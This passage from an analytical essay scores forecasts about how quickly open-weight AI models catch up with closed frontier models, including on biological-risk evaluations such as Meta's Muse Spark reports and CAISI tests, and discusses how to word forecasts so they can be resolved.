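His forecast was wrong, but his premise about secrecy may have been right. Secrecy protects a method only if competitors can't easily find out about it or reproduce it. Greenblatt described most AI companies as "very leaky". A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that reasoning had proved cheap to copy. A small open-weight model called DeepScaleR had become competitive with leading models at school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, though it was terrible at everything else. Distillation also let competitors benefit from methods they couldn't read about.

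In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published in Interconnects by mid-April 2026, Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models "did not show a growing capability margin over open models", given how much more computing power the closed models' developers had. He still expects American closed companies "to clearly draw ahead".

One of Lambert's reasons is that training now depends more on the tasks people do at work. Companies with popular coding tools can see those tasks and may be able to train directly on users' feedback. He also expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, perhaps from late 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. On that schedule, the gap might not widen visibly until 2027.

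Z.ai, at least, had no obvious financial trouble by the summer of 2026. CAISI reports that the company went public in January at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion in July. It was also planning a second listing to raise more money.

Lambert's broader claim is harder to check because he believes closed models are more robust and useful in ways benchmarks don't capture. If the measured gap stays the same, he could still say the real gap had grown. Even if the gap is wider in 2027, open-weight models could already have matched the closed models of 2025.

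### Muse Spark Open and the missing official judgement

The closest thing to the official judgement that is still missing is Meta's assessment of Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026 without public weights. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the model's chemical and biological capabilities as "likely reaching" the high-risk category before safeguards. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable because it runs the model in its own service with several layers of safeguards.

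Six months later, Meta published the weights of a related model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple desktop computers. This makes it closer than most large models to the system Adler imagined, which an amateur could download freely and run on their own machine. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's services.

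The closed Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. SecureBio reports 43.8% for o3. If both models took the same form of the test, the open version of Muse Spark could score almost six points lower than the closed one and still match o3.

The high-risk rating applies to the closed Muse Spark and does not automatically carry over to a later version with different training. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its levels by how much a model would contribute to specific catastrophic scenarios, so its "high risk" is not the same as OpenAI's High. If Meta rated Muse Spark Open high risk before safeguards, that would be the kind of developer judgement that has been missing, and it would come almost 17 months after the release of Opus 4.

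CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models without judging whether they reach a biological threshold. Its tests of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. It asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer could score as well as a right one.

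### The forecasts scored

The table shows each forecast's status as of November 2026. "Met" means the forecast came true on that test. For forecasts of a lag or a widening gap, the general column shows whether the predicted trend appeared.

| Forecast | General capability | Same biology test | Official judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler, May 2025: dangerous models widely available "soon" | Met: open-weight match for Opus 4 in July 2025 | Impossible to settle: no test named, mixed results | Not met so far, but no deadline |
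| Greenblatt, 2025: other companies will "soon" have such models | Impossible to settle: no open-weight condition | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: same reason |
| Ånestrand, 2025: AI helps novices by late 2025 | Impossible to settle: no open-weight condition | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: same reason |
| Metaculus and the Carlini question: dangerous AI by a given year | Impossible to settle: no open-weight condition | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: same reason |
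| Teran, 2026: AI runs expert workflows in two to five years | Impossible to settle: no open-weight condition | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: same reason |
| Kokotajlo, 2025: open match in 2028 for a model of February 2027 | Impossible to settle: the model is fictional | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |
| 2025 post: lag of about a year | Not met: matches came sooner | Impossible to settle: no test named | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |
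| 2026 post: lag of 6 to 12 months | Met: most later waits were in this range | Impossible to settle: no test named | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |
| Dborin, 2026: no lag by 3 December 2026 | Impossible to settle before that date | Impossible to settle: no biology test used | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: much wider gap within a couple of years | Not met: lags became shorter | Impossible to settle: no biology lag over time | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |
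| Lambert, 2026: American closed models draw ahead | Impossible to settle: no date or measure | Impossible to settle: same reason | Impossible to settle: no threshold named |

Almost all the projections that can be clearly judged right or wrong are about general capability, where Epoch AI publishes dated scores for both open-weight and closed models. Forecasters who relied on the lag in general capability had something they could check, but they had to assume biological capability would follow the same schedule. Those who wrote directly about biological danger seldom had any measure to check their projections against.

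### Wording a forecast that can be settled

A forecast can have a precise threshold and still not be useful. A 2024 question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA be at most 7%?*, counts a gap of exactly 7% as a yes and 7.1% as a no. One commenter pointed out that if every leading model gets nearly everything right, the answer will almost always be yes. In CAISI's results from July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the hardest part of GPQA and the best closed model scored 95.5%, a gap of 4.1 points. On PortBench, a private programming test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap of 36.3 points.

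A company's private experiment can settle another Manifold question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production by 2026 EOY?* A commenter doubted that any company would announce such a result. If none did, the correct answer could be yes without anyone outside knowing. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that dangerous biological capability is "unlikely to appear as a single, clear line", and that governments have yet to decide who may declare that a model has crossed one.

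A forecaster can get round some of these problems by using a score that already exists. For example:

*By 31 December 2027, SecureBio or a government institute will publish a score of at least 43.8% on the full Virology Capabilities Test for a model whose weights anyone can download. Refusals count as wrong answers. Retrained versions count if their weights are also public.*

Because o3's score is fixed, nobody has to test the closed model again or guess how it would have answered questions it refused. But the wording excludes models that can't read images, however good they are at virology. A forecaster could include them by using the text-only questions, but would then need o3's score on those.

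An official judgement needs a separate forecast that names the organisations whose statements count and specifies whether "we cannot rule it out" is enough. Anthropic concluded only that much about Opus 4, so requiring a positive finding would hold open-weight models to a stricter standard than the one that triggered the safeguards in 2025.

Such a forecast depends partly on whether anyone will publish the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some open-weight model will reach the level by the deadline, and a 30% chance that an official body would announce it if one did. The chance of an announcement is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. If the deadline passes without an announcement, the forecast has failed, but a model may still have reached the level.

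Readers can also compare forecasters who give probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If the OpenAI question resolved as yes, the January forecast of 27% scores (1 − 0.27)², or 0.53, and the later 65% scores 0.12. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Adler's "soon" can't be scored this way, even if he was right, because it isn't a probability.
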